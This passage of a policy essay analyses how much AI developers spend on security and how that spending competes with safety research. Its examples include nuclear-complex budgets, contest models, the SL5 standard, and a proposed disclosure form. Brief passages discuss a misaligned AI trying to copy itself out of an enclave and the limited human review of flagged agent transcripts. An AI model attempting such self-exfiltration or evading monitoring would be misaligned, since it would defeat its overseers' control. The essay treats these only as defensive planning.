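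The NNSA is the only one of these cases with detailed public accounts. Security makes up 6.4% to 9.0% of its 2027 weapons budget under the wider definitions, and the physical security program alone makes up 4.8%. Under the widest definition, the share in 2026 was 10.6%. So 5% to 10% of yearly spending is a fair summary of this one program, and the rough estimate for nuclear plants falls within that range. The evidence on the Manhattan Project, secret military programs and classification costs doesn't support any range.

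At Larkfield, 5% to 10% would be $170 million to $340 million a year. If Larkfield would lose a year of computing to a successful attack, those amounts fit a lottery contest with ρ between about 0.06 and 0.13. The common figure of 5% of a data center's build cost would be a much smaller share of the full cost, because the build cost leaves out the computers.

The range mostly reflects protection against intruders, thieves and insiders. The NNSA is buying better defenses against drones, but its sites also benefit from an air force that its budget doesn't pay for. A data center owner in a country with weak air defenses could spend 10% and still be exposed to missiles. An owner far from any war, with no nuclear material to guard, could reasonably spend less than 5%.

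## Count what security spending takes from production and safety work

The US nuclear weapons complex spends roughly 5% to 10% of its budget on security. An AI company that spent the same share would have less money for building models, and possibly less for making them safe. How much safety work it would lose depends on which budgets it cuts and whether the security measures also make its AI safer.

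### Production, attack and defense

The contests so far have left out what the money spent on fighting could have produced instead. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) studied rivals with no government above them, who each divide their resources between production and fighting. In a simple version, two rivals have 100 units of resources each, and the contest success function divides their combined output between them.

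1. If each spends g on fighting, they produce 200 − 2g together and get half each.
2. One more dollar of fighting raises a rival's share by m/(4g). It also lowers the combined output by a dollar, half of which would have gone to that rival.
3. The gain equals the loss when m(200 − 2g)/(4g) = 1/2, so g = 100m/(1 + m).

Each rival spends 33 on fighting and ends up with 67 when decisiveness m = 0.5, but spends 50 and ends up with 50 when m = 1. Each would have 100 if neither fought, but a rival that disarmed alone would lose everything. If each needs at least 60 to survive, both can survive when m = 0.5 but not when m = 1. Hirshleifer similarly found that anarchy lasts only if fighting isn't too decisive and incomes stay above a minimum. *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken, 2006) found that production and fighting can coexist even at high decisiveness if each side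 is a group whose members would rather leave the fighting to others.

Fighting in this example serves as both attack and defense. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, distinguish weapons, which are used to take property, from fortifications, which protect it. They focus on the possibility that nobody spends on weapons and all property is secure.

The lottery contest has a similar outcome when defenders move first. Suppose two rivals each own a site worth 100, and each would gain 10 by disrupting the other's. The table gives each rival's cost, excluding the small gain from successful attacks.

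| Situation | Defense | Attack | Expected loss | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both choose defense and attack at the same time | 8.3 | 0.8 | 9.1 | 18.2 |
| Both build visible defenses first | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Both keep a promise not to attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Stronger defenses cut the total cost by almost half because they make attacks unprofitable. The rivals still spend a combined 20 just to protect themselves from each other. Neither can safely stop unless it trusts the other's promise not to attack, so the spending makes sense for each rival even though it is wasteful for the two together. The saving also disappears if the defenses only divert an outside attacker to another site.

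### Which budget gives way

Safety work is a third use for the money. Suppose that out of every $100 million, an AI developer spends $88 million on capabilities (making its models more powerful), $10 million on safety research and $2 million on security. It then raises security spending to $10 million without raising the total.

| What the developer does | Capabilities | Safety | Security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
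| Starting budget | 88 | 10 | 2 |
| Cuts both in proportion | 80.8 | 9.2 | 10 |
| Protects capabilities | 88 | 2 | 10 |
| Protects safety | 80 | 10 | 10 |

Whether security spending displaces safety work depends on how the developer pays for it. The same increase in security can take 8% of the safety budget, 80% of it, or none.

A sudden increase in security spending may be worse for safety work than a planned one. According to Strauss and O'Reilly's *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (2026), Anthropic typically contracts for computing 12 to 18 months ahead, so its near-term costs are largely fixed. If such a company had to pay for more security right after an attack, the money would have to come from profits, new funding or spending it hadn't yet committed, such as hiring. A safety team that relies more on people than on chips could then take a disproportionate share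 of the cuts. With two years' notice, the company could order fewer chips instead.

A fast-growing company may be able to spend more on security without cutting anything else. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. If the developer in the example quadrupled its total budget while raising security to 10%, everything else could still grow 3.7-fold. A safety budget can rise every year and still be smaller than it would have been without the security spending. A reviewer should therefore compare it with the planned budget as well as with last year's.

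### The price of opening a year late

Some protections, such as building a data center underground, can delay its opening. The cost of the delay depends on when the owner starts paying for the chips.

Suppose a company leases $10 billion of chips for five years, and the value of the work they do falls by 30% a year as better chips come out. If the chips arrive on time but the building opens a year late, the company loses the first year of the lease, which accounts for 36% of the total value (1 out of 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.34 + 0.24). The delay therefore wastes $3.6 billion. It would waste $2.7 billion if the value fell by 15% a year, and $5.2 billion if it fell by 50%.

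The rate of decline is invented, but the five-year term matches the $161 billion of equipment leases that Strauss and O'Reilly found in Anthropic's filing. Those leases average about $32 billion a year. If buildings for a tenth of the equipment opened a year late, the company could pay $3.2 billion for chips it couldn't use.

Ordering the chips a year later avoids this waste and gets the company newer chips, but leaves it without the computing for a year. It could rent some in the meantime, probably at a high price. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts, and this was one of the main reasons for its operating loss.

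In the leasing example, a year's delay costs as much as a 36% chance of losing all the chips on opening day. Few owners outside a war zone face a risk that high, so protection that delays opening by a year will rarely be worth it unless an attack would cost far more than the chips. A month's delay costs about $300 million, as much as a 3% chance of that loss. Owners therefore have a strong reason to design protection before construction starts, when it is least likely to delay opening.

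### Preparing for the highest security level

The best-known scale for AI security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the RAND Corporation published in 2024. Anyone who steals a model's weights, or parameters, can run the model. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, RAND's researchers mapped 38 ways to attack an AI developer and proposed five security levels. They considered threats ranging from opportunistic criminals to the most capable states. The levels concern theft and misuse, so a high level doesn't mean a site could withstand missiles.

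The SL5 Task Force is a nonprofit effort to make Security Level 5, the highest level, achievable for AI developers. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, covers sabotage as well as theft and assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The group wants developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to.

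This approach separates spending on preparation from the slowdown in research that security restrictions cause. Secure buildings and chips with built-in protections take years to develop, but the restrictions can wait until the developer decides it needs them. Preparing early gives the developer the option to tighten security later, and that option is worth more if the developer can't predict when a state will become interested in its models.

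But the timetable may be too slow. The standard is mainly for a developer close to fully automating AI research. Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led about 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The SL5 Task Force itself thinks developers will probably automate AI research before they reach Security Level 5. An essay from the think tank IFP proposes a national sprint to reach that level.

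### Costs in time, people and openness

Under the draft standard, any work that needs direct access to a protected model's weights has to run inside an isolated enclave. Researchers can't write and run code interactively there, because all code must first pass testing and be digitally signed. The rules cover both training and mechanistic interpretability, the branch of safety research that studies how models work internally.

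Waiting for approval can slow safety research much more than production training. A training run may use one program for weeks, while an interpretability researcher may try dozens of small experiments, each based on the last. Suppose a project needs 30 experiments in a row and each takes half a day. The project takes 15 days without the approval rules, but 45 if approval adds a day to each experiment. A one-day wait before a 90-day training run adds only about 1% to its length. The safety team could therefore get a third as much done on the same budget.

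Thiergart and colleagues have tried to limit the slowdown. Outside the enclaves, on the wider protected network, AI models can run research experiments in confined environments before humans have fully reviewed their code. But this faster route doesn't help a safety researcher who needs the weights. A developer could reduce the problem by approving standard interpretability tools in advance or letting researchers do early work on a less sensitive model.

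Security also takes staff. The draft lets only people with the highest of five internal clearances enter protected areas without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes about five people, allowing for 40-hour weeks and leave, so a two-person rule takes about ten. Protected areas include every place from which someone can use the protected network, so the draft, taken literally, would require a researcher without the top clearance to have an escort just to sit at a terminal. Thiergart and colleagues call the draft preliminary and expect to refine it considerably.

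Restricted access also makes it harder for outsiders to check a developer's work. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to bring in independent evaluators and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Evaluators could still work at a company with strict security, but they would need vetting, which takes time and may exclude foreign researchers or people who won't accept restrictions on later jobs. Vetting might also deter academics who only want to spend a week testing one idea.

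Protection against theft can make sabotage easier. Training across several regions helps a run survive the loss of a site, but the draft keeps each enclave inside a single facility and limits how much data can leave it electronically. Larger transfers must go on encrypted physical storage. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training across distant sites infeasible, and list this as an open question. A developer could still send a checkpoint to a second enclave by courier each day. If the first site were lost, the saved work would survive, but the run would stop until the second site could take over.

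### How far security and safety support each other

Security competes with safety for money, engineers and researchers' time, and secrecy can hide poor safety work from people who might object to it. But safety measures do little good if a thief can run the model without them or a saboteur can plant a backdoor during training.

Many of these controls would also restrict a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developer didn't intend. If such a model tried to copy itself out of an enclave, it would face the same limit on outgoing data that a spy would. Thiergart and colleagues say defenses against states and against misaligned AI "substantially overlap", though their first draft includes no measures designed specifically for misaligned AI.

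Monitoring is probably the clearest case of overlap between security and safety work. Anthropic checks its AI agents' actions before they happen and can block dangerous ones. In August 2026 it analyzed more than a billion agent decisions and found that the system had blocked about one in 47,000, IT之家 reports. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and the roughly 50 with the highest priority go to human reviewers. Reviewers could use the same logs to detect an agent misbehaving on its own or an intruder controlling it. But if they can read only about 50 transcripts a week, also looking for intruders could leave them less attention for misbehaving AI.

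In the budget example, the developer moves $8 million to security. If it cuts capabilities and safety in proportion, safety loses $0.8 million, and the developer breaks even on safety if a tenth of the new security money also does equally useful safety work. If the developer protects capabilities instead, safety loses the whole $8 million, and all of the new security money would also have to do equally useful safety work.

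A tenth is plausible for a program of access controls and agent monitoring, but not for interceptors or concrete, which do almost nothing to restrain a misaligned AI. So hardening against military attack is the kind of security most likely to compete with safety work. Protection against insiders and hackers can support that work, as long as the rules don't slow safety researchers too much.

### What developers disclose

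No AI developer appears to publish separate spending figures for safety research, theft prevention and hardening against sabotage in its safety policies or accounts. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether security spending has displaced safety work.

Anthropic has disclosed more than most because it is preparing to go public. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' interests against the responsible development of AI, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17. An earlier version of the filing put its expected spending in the coming years at more than $895 billion, mostly on infrastructure, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*. But Strauss and O'Reilly note that the company doesn't disclose how much it pays each of its main cloud providers or how much of its contracted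 computing is in use. Those payments probably include some of its security spending, since cloud providers guard their own buildings and include the cost in their prices.

Anthropic also measured how it divided its computing between AI development and safety research during one week in July 2026. The company called computing "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research in a post quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). It also warned that safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model, so the share of computing doesn't measure the whole effort. A reviewer would also need figures for staff and money.

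In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a more detailed system for checking whether developers have slowed down. Each developer would log every computing job, sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them. In their invented example, 64% of computing goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers, 4% to detecting misuse and 4% to research that doesn't improve capabilities. Another 2% serves customers but also feeds back into training, and the remaining 7% is idle.

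Their categories don't include security. Standby chips count as idle, so a developer that kept spare capacity in case of an attack would look wasteful. Work that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities, which stops developers from presenting capabilities work as safety work but could understate how much safety work they do.

### A form for an outside reviewer

A reviewer could ask for last year's spending and this year's planned and actual spending on each line below. The dollar lines should add up to the total in the developer's audited accounts, with each dollar counted once. Controls that serve both security and safety get their own line so the developer can't count them twice or choose whichever label looks better. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects to discourage mislabeling, and a reviewer could do the same here.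 Detailed figures for each site should stay confidential because they could show an attacker where protection is weak.

| Line | What it covers | What to report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protection against sabotage | Guards, walls, air defense, protected power and cooling | Dollars, staff |
| Protection against theft | Isolated networks, encryption, shielding | Dollars, staff, computing |
| Controls that serve security and safety | Access limits, two-person approval, monitoring of AI agents | Dollars, staff, computing |
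| Spare capacity and recovery | Standby chips, stored parts, backups, drills | Dollars, staff, idle computing |
| Safety research | Work meant to make models safer, including interpretability | Dollars, staff, computing |
| Capabilities | Research and training that make models more powerful | Dollars, staff, computing |
| Customers and other costs | Running models for customers, sales, administration | Dollars, staff, computing |
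| Security inside suppliers' prices | Protection that cloud and leasing companies provide (already in the lines above) | Estimated dollars, with a range |
| Delay | Openings and training runs that security held up | Months, value of unused chips |
| Approval times | Waits for safety and capabilities experiments, listed separately | Typical and longest wait in days |
| Outside access | Researchers who asked for access and those who got it | Number of people, days waited |
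| What gave way | Budgets that fell below plan when security spending rose | Dollars, computing, staff moved |
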